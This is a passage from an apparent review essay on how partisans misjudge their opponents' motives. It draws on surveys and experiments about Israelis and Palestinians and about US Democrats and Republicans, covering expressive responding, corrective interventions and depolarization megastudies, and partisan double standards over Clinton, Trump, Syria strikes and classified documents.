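The surveys of Israelis and Palestinians allow a rough check on accuracy, because each people rated both its own motives and the other's. By this standard, Israelis were almost exactly right about Palestinian hatred, which they rated 3.27 and Palestinians rated 3.29. But they underestimated love as a Palestinian motive, rating it 2.23 when Palestinians rated it 3.34. Palestinians saw far more hatred in Israelis (3.45) than Israelis reported (2.30), but came closer on love (2.77 against 3.10).

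So the two sides misjudged each other in different ways. But self-reports are an imperfect measure. Waytz and colleagues suggest that people in a weaker group may find it more acceptable to express anger and hatred openly. If so, the low figure that Israelis gave for their own hatred may partly reflect what they were willing to tell an interviewer.

The first American study is harder to use in this way. Only 19% of its participants were Republicans, so the ratings of people's "own party" are mostly Democrats' views of Democrats, and the ratings of the "other party" are mostly Democrats' views of Republicans. The two sets of ratings could differ because the parties differ. The asymmetry did not vary detectably with participants' party, but the small number of Republicans made any difference harder to detect.

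*Negative partisanship is not more prevalent than positive partisanship* (2022), by Lee, Lelkes and colleagues, is a better source on Americans' own motives. The researchers used several nationally representative surveys and found that most Americans' attachment to a party was either equally positive and negative or more positive than negative. The exceptions were people who lean toward a party without fully identifying with it, who were mainly against the other one. One survey asked people directly how hatred of the other party affected their choice of party, according to Sanders's summary for the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers also ran experiments in which people could use money to help their own side or hurt the other, and found that the two behaviours were roughly balanced.

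By their own account, only a minority of people base their politics mainly on hatred of the other party. A partisan who explains the other side's behaviour chiefly by hatred is therefore wrong about most of its supporters. People may flatter themselves in surveys, but the experiments did not rely on self-description and had similar results.

Northwestern University's *Republicans and Democrats hate the other side* (2020), however, describes a paper in *Science* by Eli Finkel and others, which concluded that Americans hate the opposing party more than they love their own. Much of the evidence for that view comes from the 0-to-100 warmth ratings that Iyengar and colleagues also used. According to figures that Hughes and Stewart cite, partisans' average rating of the other party fell from the mid-40s in 1988 to the low 20s in 2016, while their rating of their own party fell from the mid-70s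 to the mid-60s. In 2016, their rating of the other party was nearly twice as far below the neutral 50 as their rating of their own party was above it.

These ratings may overstate how hostile people are toward their opponents in daily life. People express more negative views when they fill in a survey themselves than when an interviewer asks the questions, as Good Authority points out, and the American election surveys have moved toward self-completion since 2012. The Niskanen Center adds that when people rate a party, they think more about leaders such as Donald Trump and Barack Obama than about voters such as their own relatives.

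Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure feelings, not motives. Someone may detest the other party and still vote for a tax credit because it would help their neighbours. Finkel's conclusion and Lee's could both be true, if many people dislike their opponents intensely but choose their party for other reasons. Judging people's intentions depends on what moves them to act, and Lee and colleagues come closer to measuring that.

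Partisans also seem to exaggerate how much the other side dislikes them. Annenberg School for Communication's *Democrats and Republicans Dislike Each Other Far Less Than Most Believe* describes a study in which at least 70% of each party overestimated how much the other party disliked and dehumanized them. In their fourth study, Hartman and colleagues asked people to guess how the average Democrat and the average Republican rated each other, and people guessed that the two sides thought even less of each other than they actually did.

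Some of this exaggeration may come from the surveys. In *American partisans misperceive the diversity, not the extremity, of other partisans' attitudes*, Lelkes argues that a popular way of asking the question, together with inattentive participants, makes people seem considerably more wrong about how extreme the average opponent is than they are. Lelkes argues that partisans do underestimate how much the people on each side differ from one another. This would matter for motives too, because someone who thinks the other party is uniform can assume that all its members share the hatred of its angriest ones.

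Misjudging the other side's values could lead people to misjudge its motives. In experiments that *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews, liberals and conservatives each expected a typical member of their own side to care more about moral norms in a dilemma than a typical opponent would. When people gave their own answers, the two groups did not reliably differ in their concern for those norms. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* reports that people exaggerated the moral differences between the two groups, mostly by underestimating how far the other side shared their values. They also overestimated how strongly typical members of their own side held those values, so hostility does not explain all of the error.

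### Do people mean what they answer?

Some partisans may not believe the harsh things they tell researchers. *Expressive responding* means giving a survey answer to show support for one's side, whether or not one believes it. A Republican who rates Democrats' hatred at 7 might be doing little more than identifying as a Republican.

Bullock and three other political scientists paid people for correct answers to factual questions about politics, and the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers narrowed substantially. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found that payment had a similar effect on partisans' reports about the economy. So some of the apparent disagreement about facts came from people cheering for their party, or at least from not trying hard to answer correctly.

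Omer Yair and Gregory Huber tried a method without payment. In surveys, partisans tend to rate people from the other party as less attractive. When Yair and Huber let respondents rate a person's values as well, the gap in attractiveness ratings shrank. Respondents who had another way to express their dislike relied less on the question about looks. Dislike may distort ratings of motives in the same way, since a survey that asks only whether the other party acts from hatred gives people who simply dislike it no other way to say so.

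In their fifth study, Waytz and colleagues tested whether paying people for accuracy would change how they judged the other party's motives. They recruited 331 people who felt closer to one of the two parties, 20% of them Republicans. Everyone rated how much love and hate motivated their own party, then the opposing party. All learned that the researchers would compare their answers about the opposing party with what its own members had said. Some also learned that whoever guessed most accurately would receive $12.

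| Rating of the opposing party (scale 1 to 7) | No payment offered | $12 prize offered |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 5.27 | 4.35 |
| Love | 3.89 | 4.70 |

Participants who were not offered the prize thought that their opponents acted more from hate than from love, and those who were offered it thought the reverse. Those offered the prize were also a little more optimistic that the parties could resolve their disagreements (3.52 against 3.14 on a 7-point scale) and a little less inclined to think that members of the other party could never change. They were not reliably more willing to negotiate or more likely to expect an agreement good for both parties.

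The prize went to whoever best matched the opponents' description of themselves, so more generous answers when money is at stake don't necessarily show that people know better than they let on. Suppose a Democrat believes that Republicans act from hatred and hide it. To win, she should write down a low number for hate, because she expects Republicans to claim a low number. Her answer will look generous even though her opinion hasn't changed. This objection is strongest for people who suspect bad faith, since they think opponents' stated motives differ from their real ones.

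A second reason for doubt is that the payment may have prompted agreeable guesses more than accurate ones. Most participants were Democrats guessing about Republicans, and the Republicans in the study gave their own party 4.02 for love and 4.23 for hate. The prize moved the average guess about hate from 5.27 to 4.35, close to the Republicans' own rating. But it also moved the guess about love from 3.89, which was nearly right, to 4.70, which was too high. The comparison is rough because the guesses include those of Republicans about Democrats and the study had fewer than 70 Republicans. Still, people who heard about the prize seem to have guessed more kindly on both questions, whether or not that made their guesses more accurate.

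With one winner among roughly 165 people, the prize was worth about 7 cents per person on average, which seems like little reason to change one's mind. The announcement may have mattered more than the money, because people learned from it that a correct answer existed and that their opponents had supplied it. Such a prize is useful for making people consider how their opponents see themselves, but it doesn't show what people privately think moves their opponents. Researchers could learn that only by asking people both what their opponents would say moves them and what they themselves think does.

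Payment doesn't always have such an effect. Puryear and colleagues offered half of their 700 participants $0.50 if their estimates of how many people approved of blatant wrongs came within 5% of the true figures. The estimates for opponents fell by about 3 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. Puryear and colleagues take this as a sign that most responses were sincere, though they concede that $0.50 is a small sum. They add that other researchers have found expressive responding to be modest, and that people often find ways to justify to themselves what they have said.

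The experiments with partners give better evidence that people really held these beliefs. If people had said they doubted their opponents' decency only to support their own side, they would already have assumed that a partner condemned embezzlement, and learning it would have given them no reason to become more willing to work with that partner. In the smaller of the two experiments, with 174 people, the share who asked to switch partners fell from 25.6% to 11.9%.

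But people who think badly of their opponents don't necessarily treat them badly. Tappin and McKay (2019), in *Moral Polarization and Out-Party Hostility in the US Political Context*, asked 1,354 American partisans to rate how well traits such as "honest", "fair" and "manipulative" described the average voter of each party. Participants rated the two parties very differently. The typical participant saw their own party's voters as having the good traits and the other party's voters as having more of the bad traits than the good.

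Participants then played a game for real money with two supporters of their own party and three of the other. They could take $5 for themselves, give $2.50 to each member of their own party's group including themselves, or give $2.50 to all six players. Giving to everyone cost them no more than giving only to their own group, so Tappin and McKay counted the choice to leave opponents out as hostility.

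Only 16.8% of participants in the first study and 14.5% in the second refused. About 58% in both gave to everyone, and the rest kept the $5. People who saw a bigger moral gap between the parties were more likely to refuse, but even at the largest possible gap the estimated chance of refusing was only 21% in the first study and 17% in the second, compared with 8% for people who saw no gap.

The game is only weak evidence that partisans' moral condemnation is partly talk. People who really believed that the average opponent was dishonest and malicious might be expected to withhold a free gift, but the sums were small, the researchers paid out for only one group of six, and refusing to give strangers $2.50 would do nothing to stop a party one feared. A voter can sincerely believe that the other party's leaders mean harm and still see no point in making three of its supporters slightly poorer.

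Hostility in such games can also rise when the moral divide is deeper. Weisel and Böhm, whose experiments Tappin and McKay adapted, found that German participants acted with more hostility toward supporters of the NPD, a party widely regarded as neo-Nazi, than toward supporters of other parties. In *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, they conclude that hatred can be a real motive in conflict, depending partly on how much enmity there is between the groups and whether they are divided over morality. Partisans are most likely to suspect hatred under these same conditions.

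## Experiments that try to correct the judgement

People might judge their opponents' motives more accurately if they had more facts or thought about them differently. Researchers have told partisans what the other side believes, warned them about naive realism, and asked them to imagine the sides reversed or consider how an opponent reached a different view. Most of these experiments measured how people felt about their opponents afterwards, or how far they would go to beat them. Few measured what people thought their opponents intended, and fewer tested whether those judgements had become more accurate.

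### Telling people what the other side thinks

Partisans tend to overestimate how badly the other side thinks of them, which may affect the motives they assign to it. Lees and Cikara (2019), in *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*, asked people how the other party's supporters would view something their own party had done. Their guesses were too negative, and those who guessed least accurately were also more likely to think the other party was deliberately obstructive. People who then learned the other side's real answers saw it as less obstructive. The correction worked best on those who had been most wrong, as we would expect if they were using the information.

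This is one of the few corrections to an attribution of motive that researchers have tested, but its effect seems to wear off quickly. Landry, Schooler and colleagues (2022) note in *Reducing Explicit Blatant Dehumanization by Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions* that the effect did not last a week, and they cite a study that repeated the immediate result in nine countries.

Landry and colleagues studied *dehumanization*, or regarding people as less than fully human. In an earlier survey, partisans had rated their opponents on a scale from 0 (ape) to 100 (fully human). According to *Many Americans Don't See Their Political Rivals as People* (Simmons, 2022), each side rated the other about 20 to 30 points below fully human but expected to be rated 60 points below. Landry and colleagues told people about this overestimate in a 45-second message. They ran three experiments with 4,154 partisans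 in total. In the largest, a nationally representative sample of 2,127 people answered the same questions straight after the message and again about a week later.

The table shows how much lower the scores were among people who read the message than among people who read nothing. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Straight after | About a week later |
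|---|---|---|
| Seeing opponents as less than human | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Cold feelings toward opponents | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Wish to keep opponents at a distance | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Willingness to harm the other party at the country's expense | 0.10 | 0.06 (not significant) |

The message affected Republicans less than Democrats, and a week later, Republicans who had read it felt no warmer toward Democrats than those in the comparison group did. Because the comparison group read nothing, some of the change may have come just from raising the subject of dehumanization. Landry told Simmons that he did not know how many partisans really see their rivals as subhuman. Some may have given low ratings as an insult and reconsidered after reading the message.

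Mernyk, Pink and colleagues used a similar method in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence* (2022). Partisans overestimated the other party's support for political violence, or its willingness to engage in it, by 245% to 442%. In two experiments, the researchers showed some participants their own guess beside the true figure. These participants' answers about their own side were then less favourable to violence, by 34% in one experiment and 44% in the other. In the second experiment, they were still less willing to engage in violence a month later.

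The correction did not make people like their opponents more. One explanation is that people support violence partly as a defence against an attack they expect. Someone can stop expecting an attack and still dislike their opponents, so dislike and suspicion may need different treatments.

Two other studies had similar results. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes experiments in which Jewish and Arab citizens opposed violence more strongly after learning that the other group overwhelmingly opposed it. According to *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective*, You and Lee found that partisans overestimated how much their own side disliked the other, and that correcting this reduced both support for violence and dislike of the other side.

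### When someone disputes the correction

Nobody challenged the researchers' figures in these experiments, but in politics a party's rivals have strong reason to challenge claims that make it look good. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, tested what happens when people hear such a challenge.

Druckman randomly assigned 1,384 American partisans to four groups. The first received no correction. The second read a correction describing what the other party's supporters had really said about violence and undemocratic practices. The third read the correction with a warning that polls can be unreliable, as they had been in the 2020 election. The fourth read the correction with evidence that pointed the other way, such as a study in which more than 95% of the other party's supporters would vote for a candidate who took anti-democratic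 positions. The averages below, on scales from 0 to 100, come from the working version of the paper, *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy* (2022).

| What participants saw | Support for violence | Support for undemocratic practices |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.9 | 27.9 |
| Correction | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Correction and a warning about polls | 14.5 | 26.1 |
| Correction and contrary evidence | 12.8 | 24.4 |

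The warning about polls removed nearly all of the correction's effect, and the contrary evidence removed most of it. Unbiased readers might have responded the same way. The correction relied on a poll, so learning that polls can be badly wrong is a reason to give it less weight. The contrary evidence was also real, so it is hard to say how favourably a fair-minded reader should have viewed the other party after seeing it.

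In *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024) surveyed 9,810 people repeatedly. They found that perceptions of the other party varied so much over time that, for many people, this variation would probably outweigh any correction within a month. They also reviewed 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and judged the evidence for corrections weak. In their own experiments, with 2,846 people, changing what participants believed about the other party had no consistent effect on their hostility. They concluded that people hold these perceptions too loosely for them to be a major cause of hostility.

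### Warning people about the bias

Another approach explains a mistake that everyone tends to make, without giving people any facts about their opponents. In 2014, the psychologist Meytal Nasie and colleagues tried this with Jewish Israelis and, separately, with Palestinian citizens of Israel. They taught some participants about naive realism, the tendency to assume that one's own view of the world is objective. Among participants with hawkish views, those taught about it were more open to the other side's account of the conflict than those who were not.

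People can become more open to hearing the other side's account without judging its motives more fairly. A hawkish Israeli might agree to hear the Palestinian account and still conclude that hatred drives the rocket fire. But if people suspect bad faith because they think the truth is obvious, learning that it may look different to others should weaken the suspicion. The risk, which Kahan described, is that people learn about a bias and then notice it only in their opponents.

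### Reversing the case

In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston published the experiment that Kunda described, in which people judged unwelcome research more fairly after imagining the opposite result. They called this strategy "considering the opposite". In their second experiment, participants chose questions to find out whether someone had a particular personality trait, such as extraversion. People tend to choose questions that invite confirming answers, but participants chose more evenly when the researchers drew their attention to the opposite trait. A critic who suspects that a president ordered an air strike to escape a scandal could use the same method by asking what the president would have done if the reasons were honest, and looking for evidence of that too. Neither experiment involved political parties, so it is uncertain whether the method would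 work as well for people judging a politician they detest.

Other exercises expose a double standard by asking people to judge their own group first. In Spain, the neuroscientist Emile Bruneau and colleagues asked people how responsible they were for violence by members of their own group, then how responsible Muslims were for attacks by other Muslims. Participants then blamed Muslims less, and the effect was still present a year later, which is unusually long. However, the exercise concerned collective blame, not motives.

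Exposing a double standard also leaves people to choose which standard to keep. Suppose a voter realises that she condemned a dirty trick by the other party and excused the same trick by her own. She could become consistent by condemning both or by excusing both.

### Understanding how an opponent thinks

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test", in which a person answers questions as a political opponent would and passes if judges cannot tell the answers from a real opponent's. The name refers to the mathematician Alan Turing's suggestion of testing a machine by whether a judge could tell its written answers from a person's. Caplan was replying to the economist Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals could explain conservatives' views better than conservatives could explain liberals' views.

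Understanding an opponent's argument should help people judge the opponent's motives. To infer motives from support for a policy using Bayes' rule, an observer must estimate how likely a well-meaning politician would be to support it. Someone who can't think of a good argument for the policy will put that probability too low and see support for it as a sign of bad faith.

But Caplan proposed the test as a measure of understanding, not a treatment, and researchers still need to show that practising for it changes how people judge motives. It may not, because people can recite an argument perfectly and still think it is a pretext. A critic of voter identification laws, for instance, might explain the fraud-prevention argument as well as any supporter, while believing that supporters want fewer people to vote.

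*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) included two related exercises. In one, participants gave their views on divisive issues and then answered again as if they had grown up in different circumstances. In the other, they read about painful experiences behind opponents' views. Republicans, for example, read about someone who opposed guns because a friend's murderer had obtained one without a proper background check. These exercises reduced dislike of the other party by only about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

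A related approach had some success in Alam and Gill (2024), *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*. They told participants how one opponent's views had formed, explained that experience shapes everyone's politics and suggested that opponents could change. Both Democrats and Republicans then felt less cold toward the other party. In later experiments Democrats became more compassionate, while Republicans became less angry and contemptuous but no more compassionate. Knowing how people came to their views may make them easier to forgive, but it doesn't reveal whether they act from care, self-interest or hatred.

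### How large the effects are and how long they last

Voelkel and colleagues chose 25 treatments from 252 submitted by researchers and practitioners, and tested them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. They used the same questions and comparison group for every treatment, which made the treatments easier to compare. Twenty-three treatments reduced dislike of the other party. The average reduction across all 25 was 5 points on a 100-point scale, equivalent to about eight years of the rise in dislike since 1978. In a game with real money, participants also gave opponents an average of 2.2 cents more out of 50.

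The most effective treatment, which reduced dislike by 10.5 points, was a video originally made as a brewery's advertisement. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes how strangers in the video build furniture in pairs and then learn that they strongly disagree about a political issue. All three pairs choose to stay and talk about it over a beer.

About two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues followed up on ten of the treatments that had reduced dislike. Six still had a detectable effect, but on average only about a third of the original reduction remained. The effects on support for undemocratic practices had almost entirely disappeared.

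*Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, combined 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The average treatment reduced dislike by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect faded within two weeks. The researchers also tried giving people several treatments in one sitting or repeating treatments over time, but neither approach overcame these limits. In Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), Westwood argues that efforts to change individuals will keep failing while politics and the media reward outrage. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, the three researchers still consider genuine dialogue the most effective tool, although it is slow and hard to provide on a large scale.

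One result in the megastudy bears on the idea that perceived threat makes people see malice. Some participants read that their own party was dominating American politics and would continue to do so. This should have reduced their hostility if it came from fear of losing power, but they disliked the other party as much as before. They may not have believed the message, and the researchers measured dislike, not the motives people assigned to opponents, so perceived threat could still make people see malice.

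The treatment that dealt most directly with judgements of motives asked people whether their opponents would accept terrible events, such as many deaths from COVID-19, to improve their chances of winning the next election. Participants then learned that the average opponent would not. This reduced dislike of opponents more than most of the other treatments did, but it also increased people's support for undemocratic practices by their own party. Three other treatments also increased this support, and the political groups responsible for the increase varied by treatment.

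Alam and Gill, who view partisan animosity as blame, also suggest new treatments that would address the judgements that make blame more or less intense, including whether opponents meant to cause harm. These treatments are untested, but they would target beliefs about intentions more directly than most of those in the megastudy.

### Less dislike or better judgement?

None of the eight outcomes in the megastudy measured what people thought their opponents intended, so its results can't show whether anyone became a better judge of motives. People who assign kinder motives after a treatment may not be more accurate. Suppose 15% of a party's supporters approve of political violence, and one opponent guesses 45% while another guesses 5%. A heart-warming film that lowers both guesses by 5 points makes the first guess more accurate and the second less accurate.

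A treatment that improved judgement would make people who are too trusting think worse of the other side. The corrections to beliefs about violence could in principle do this, because they give people the true figure. But nearly everyone in these experiments started by thinking too badly of the other side, so the results don't show whether overly trusting people would also correct themselves.

Several treatments could make people more charitable than the facts warrant. The brewery's advertisement shows three pairs who all chose to stay, which is poor evidence of how a typical opponent would behave. When a prize was on offer, participants in Waytz and colleagues' experiment overestimated how much love their opponents reported. Corrective messages can also contain errors. In their first two experiments, Landry and colleagues told people that Democrats and Republicans considered each other equally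 human. Later research found that the parties differed, so the researchers dropped the claim from their third experiment.

Dias and colleagues also gave some participants false statistics that made the other party look worse than the participants had thought. *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization* (2024) reports that these participants readily accepted the figures but did not become more hostile. If people adopt a false figure as easily as a true one, their accuracy depends on who supplies the figures, and a change of mind after a correction does not show that they have become better judges. Because the participants' hostility did not change with their beliefs, a researcher who measures only dislike can't tell whether those beliefs have become more or less accurate.

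Facts about a party's voters are also of limited use for judging its politicians. Learning that nearly all of the other party's supporters reject violence is a good reason to think better of a neighbour who votes for it, but a much weaker reason to trust the party's leader, who has different interests and a public record that people can examine.

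## Polls and studies of real politicians

Researchers who invent a governor can change his party and keep everything else the same. They can't do that with Bill Clinton or Donald Trump, whose records differ in many ways. But pollsters can ask the same question under presidents of different parties, compare politicians who face similar accusations, or track opinions of a public figure who switches sides. Something besides party always changes too, and a comparison is weaker evidence of bias if that other change would have altered a fair-minded person's judgment.

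### Private morals and public duty

In 2011 the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), an American polling organisation, asked whether an elected official who commits an immoral act in private life can still behave ethically in public life. The question names no politician and concerns how much private conduct reveals about a person's character in public life. PRRI asked it again in October 2016, days after the release of a recording in which Trump, then the Republican nominee, boasted of groping women, and again in 2020. The figures below are the percentages who said such an official can behave ethically. They come from PRRI's *Backing Trump, White Evangelicals Flip Flop on Importance of Candidate Character* (2016) and *The Diminishing Importance of Personal Morality in Politics, 2011-2020*.

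| Group | 2011 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 44 | 61 | 57 |
| Republicans | 36 | 70 | 71 |
| Democrats | 49 | 61 | 47 |
| White evangelical Protestants | 30 | 72 | 68 |
| White mainline Protestants | 38 | 60 | 63 |
| No religious affiliation | 63 | 60 | 53 |

White evangelicals, most of whom supported Trump, moved by 42 points in five years. The 2016 survey reached only 1,005 adults, so the figure for any one religious group could be off by several points, but not by 42. People can sincerely change their minds about a general principle, but in October 2016 Trump had never held public office, so he had no record there from which anyone could have learned that a man with his private life would govern ethically.

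The 2011 answers may not have been neutral either. Anthony Weiner, a Democratic congressman, resigned that year after sending women sexually explicit messages, and the survey included questions about officials who do this, according to PRRI's *Financial Misconduct Worse than Sexual Misconduct for Public Officials*. Some Republicans who took the strict view may have been thinking of him. Democrats also became 12 points more lenient in 2016, which is odd if they were answering to hurt Trump, and then went back. They may have been thinking of Bill Clinton, whose wife was their nominee and whose past Trump was bringing up.

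The political scientists David Campbell and Geoffrey Layman tested whether people answer PRRI's question with a particular politician in mind. In a national survey after the 2018 elections, they randomly gave each person one of three versions, as they explain in Good Authority. The first was the original. In the second, people first read that many of Trump's supporters had argued for the statement. In the third, they read that many of Clinton's supporters had done so when he was president.

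Among white evangelicals, 6% of those who read Trump's name said that a privately immoral official can't be ethical in public life, compared with 27% of those who read Clinton's. Among Catholic Republicans, the figures were 14% and 54%. Catholics who weren't Republicans were much more likely to say this when they read Trump's name, and white evangelicals who weren't Republicans were slightly more likely to.

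The statement was about any elected official, so the name in the introduction shouldn't have mattered. A defender of the Republicans could argue that Clinton's conduct was worse, because he had an affair with an intern in the White House and gave misleading testimony about it, whereas the affairs attributed to Trump came before his presidency. But that wouldn't explain the opposite lean among Catholics outside the party. Some people may also have been reacting to the mention of a politician's supporters rather than to the politician, but that would still be a partisan reaction to a general question.

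Evangelicals also became more lenient toward Clinton. About 60% took the strict view in 2011, but only 27% did in 2018, even when reminded of him. Some may have removed a double standard by dropping the stricter rule.

Gallup has asked Americans to choose between a president who sets a good moral example but disagrees with them politically and one who agrees with them but sets a bad example. In 1994, Democrats preferred the good example by 54% to 37%, but by 1999 they preferred agreement. In February 1999, just after the Senate acquitted Clinton, 75% of Republicans chose the good example and 17% chose agreement. In October 2019, as the House considered impeaching Trump, six in ten Republicans preferred agreement, while 75% of Democrats chose the good example and 19% chose agreement.

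Gallup's *Partisans Switch Sides in Presidential Attributes Trade-Off* (2019) concludes that people answer with the current president in mind. A consistent person could change their answer if the immorality in question became worse. A Democrat could therefore defend switching by judging Trump's offences much graver than Clinton's, but a Republican could defend the opposite switch only by judging Clinton's much graver. Since these judgments can't both be right, it is simpler to suppose that many people in both parties adjusted the principle to suit the president.

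### Missile strikes on Syria

In August 2013, after a chemical attack on Syrian civilians, President Barack Obama, a Democrat, proposed missile strikes against the Syrian government and asked Congress to approve them. The strikes never took place. In April 2017, after another chemical attack, Trump struck a Syrian air base without asking Congress. ABC News and The Washington Post polled Americans both times, with these percentages in support:

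| Question | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed strikes, 28 August to 1 September 2013 | 43 | 42 |
| Proposed strikes, later in 2013 | 22 | 38 |
| Trump's strike, April 2017 | 86 | 37 |
| Further strikes, April 2017 | 65 | 19 |

In *Partisan bias and public opinion on Trump's Syria strike* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2017), the law professor Ilya Somin compares the two middle rows and finds the Republicans' change hard to explain except by partisan bias. He argues that the case for striking was at least as strong in 2013, and that the risk was lower because Russian troops had not yet arrived to help the Syrian government. He grants that Democrats look more consistent partly because Obama never acted, and that more of them might have supported him if he had.

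The wording of the questions differed in important ways. In 2013 the pollsters asked about "the United States launching missile strikes", which could have meant a long campaign. In 2017 they asked about "President Trump's decision" to launch one strike on one base, which was already over. Naming Trump can't explain much of the gap, because CBS News left out his name in 2017 and still found 84% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats in favour, according to the poll-collecting website PollingReport. In the 2013 CBS News and New York Times poll, support was 28% among Republicans and 41% among Democrats, according to The Christian Post's *Polls*.

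Whether a strike is proposed or finished probably matters more. A sensible person might oppose a proposed strike that could grow into a war and accept a finished one that didn't. WEIS Radio's *51 percent back US strike on Syria* reports a 2017 question about further strikes, which is a better match for the proposals of 2013. Republican support was 65%, 21 points lower than for the strike already made but still 22 points above the party's highest figure in 2013. Among Democrats, support fell from 42% in the first poll of 2013 to 19%. By this comparison, the two parties moved by almost the same amount in opposite directions, and the Democrats no longer look consistent. The match isn't perfect, since a person may think that one strike was right and a second unnecessary.

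Opinion also changed within 2013, while the president and the accusation against Syria stayed the same. ABC News' *Six in 10 Oppose U.S.-Only Strike on Syria* (2013) reported no party gap. A week later, after Obama had begun to press his case, the share of Republicans who opposed the strikes had risen from 55% to 71%, according to ABC News' *Opposition to Striking Syria Advances With Nearly Two-Thirds Now Opposed* (2013). Pew Research Center surveys found a larger rise over the same period, from 40% to 70%, according to Washington Free Beacon's *Opposition to Syria Airstrikes Surges*. Independents' opposition rose too, by 15 points, so part of the Republican change reflected a general decline in support. The rest fits the idea that Republicans came to see the strikes as Obama's.

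Still, a consistent rule could produce much of this, since a voter may reasonably support strikes only when they trust the person ordering them. *Public Supports Syria Missile Strikes, but Few See a 'Clear Plan'* (Pew Research Center, 2017) reported that 61% of Republicans but only 11% of Democrats thought Trump had a clear plan for Syria. Yet 45% of Democrats approved of the strikes, so many of them could support an act by a president whose judgement they doubted. None of these polls measured what people thought either president wanted, so they are evidence about trust more than about motives.

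The rule about trust is harder to apply to procedure, because whether a president needs permission to go to war should not depend on who the president is. In 2013, 78% of voters said that Obama should get the consent of Congress before using force. In 2018, 60% said the same of Trump, and the drop came mainly from Republicans, according to Fox News' *Majority approves of airstrikes to punish Syria*. The best excuse for the change is that Obama had asked for consent, which may have made it seem normal. Somin thinks Democrats have relaxed their standards in a similar way. He cites the sociologists Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas, who found that the movement against George W. Bush's wars largely disappeared under Obama because many of its activists were Democrats.

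### Classified documents

In January 2023 Americans learned that Joe Biden's lawyers had found classified documents from his vice presidency in his home and a private office. The FBI was already investigating Trump for keeping classified documents at his Florida estate, and a lawyer for Mike Pence, Trump's former vice president, soon found some at Pence's home. In mid-January YouGov asked 1,500 adult citizens whether Biden and Trump had taken the documents intentionally, a more direct question about intention than most polls include. About two weeks later it asked about Pence as well.

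| Percentage who said he took the documents intentionally | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Biden | 17 | 70 |
| Trump | 71 | 31 |
| Pence | 32 | 21 |

The cases differed. According to Truthout, a left-leaning news site, Trump had obstructed the National Archives' attempts to recover the papers for more than a year, and the FBI found over 100 more classified documents after his lawyers had stated that he had none left. Biden's lawyers reported their find to the Archives. Resisting the return of papers is evidence of wanting to keep them, although returning them promptly doesn't prove that someone took them by accident. Someone who knew these facts and judged both men by the same standard would therefore be more likely to see intent in Trump's case than in Biden's, as most Democrats did.

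The reverse order is harder to justify. Republicans could point out that the White House had kept quiet about Biden's documents for two months, which looked like concealment. They also saw the facts differently, with 53% thinking Trump had cooperated in returning the papers and only 23% thinking Biden had. Their verdicts on intent make more sense given those beliefs, but the poll can't show whether they believed Trump had cooperated because they trusted different news sources or because they wanted it to be true.

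Pence's case is a useful comparison for Biden's because both were former vice presidents whose own lawyers found the papers and handed them over. Republicans were more than three times as likely to see intent in Biden's case as in Pence's, and Democrats were about twice as likely to see it in Pence's as in Biden's. Some of the Republican gap could be because Biden's papers were known by then to have turned up in more than one place. The Democrats' gap was smaller, at 15 points, but the facts gave them little reason to see intent more often in Pence's case. In YouGov (2023), the poll that included Pence, 51% of Republicans also said that Trump's and Biden's offences were about the same. That is hard to reconcile with Republicans seeing intent so much more often in one of those cases than in the other, though different people may have given the two answers.

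Later evidence cast doubt on the view of the Democrats who trusted Biden most. In February 2024 Robert Hur, the special counsel who investigated Biden, reported evidence that Biden had wilfully kept classified material after his vice presidency, though Hur did not think it would prove Biden's guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Prosecutors charged Trump with wilfully keeping documents and obstructing their recovery, but a judge dismissed the case before trial, so no jury decided what he had intended.

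People found it easier to admit that their own side's politician had done wrong than that he had meant to. In an ABC News/Ipsos poll from January 2023, 47% of Republicans said Trump had handled classified documents inappropriately, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's handling of classified documents is 'more serious' than Biden's*. That is 16 points more than the share who told YouGov he had taken them on purpose. The two polls asked different questions, but people also forgive carelessness in an ally more easily than intent.

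### Two convictions

In 2024 a New York jury convicted Trump of falsifying business records to hide a hush-money payment. Less than two weeks later a Delaware jury convicted Hunter Biden, the president's son, of buying a gun illegally. Supporters of each family accused prosecutors of bad faith, saying the case was politically motivated.

Park, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Partisan Social Identity in the 2024 Presidential Election*, studied 231 students at a large Southern university, of whom 132 were Republicans or leaned Republican and 99 were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The students read a short, neutral article about Donald Trump's conviction and another about the conviction of President Biden's son Hunter, in random order. After each article, they listed reasons why the conviction should and shouldn't count against Trump or, in Hunter's case, against President Biden. They then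 answered six questions about whether each conviction was politically motivated.

*Donald Trump and Hunter Biden convictions shed light on the mental gymnastics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Republican students wrote more in Trump's defence than Democratic students did, while Democratic students wrote more in defence of the Bidens. The pattern was clearest among strong partisans. Students who wrote more defences were also more likely to call the conviction political, and party predicted that belief independently of the defences they listed.

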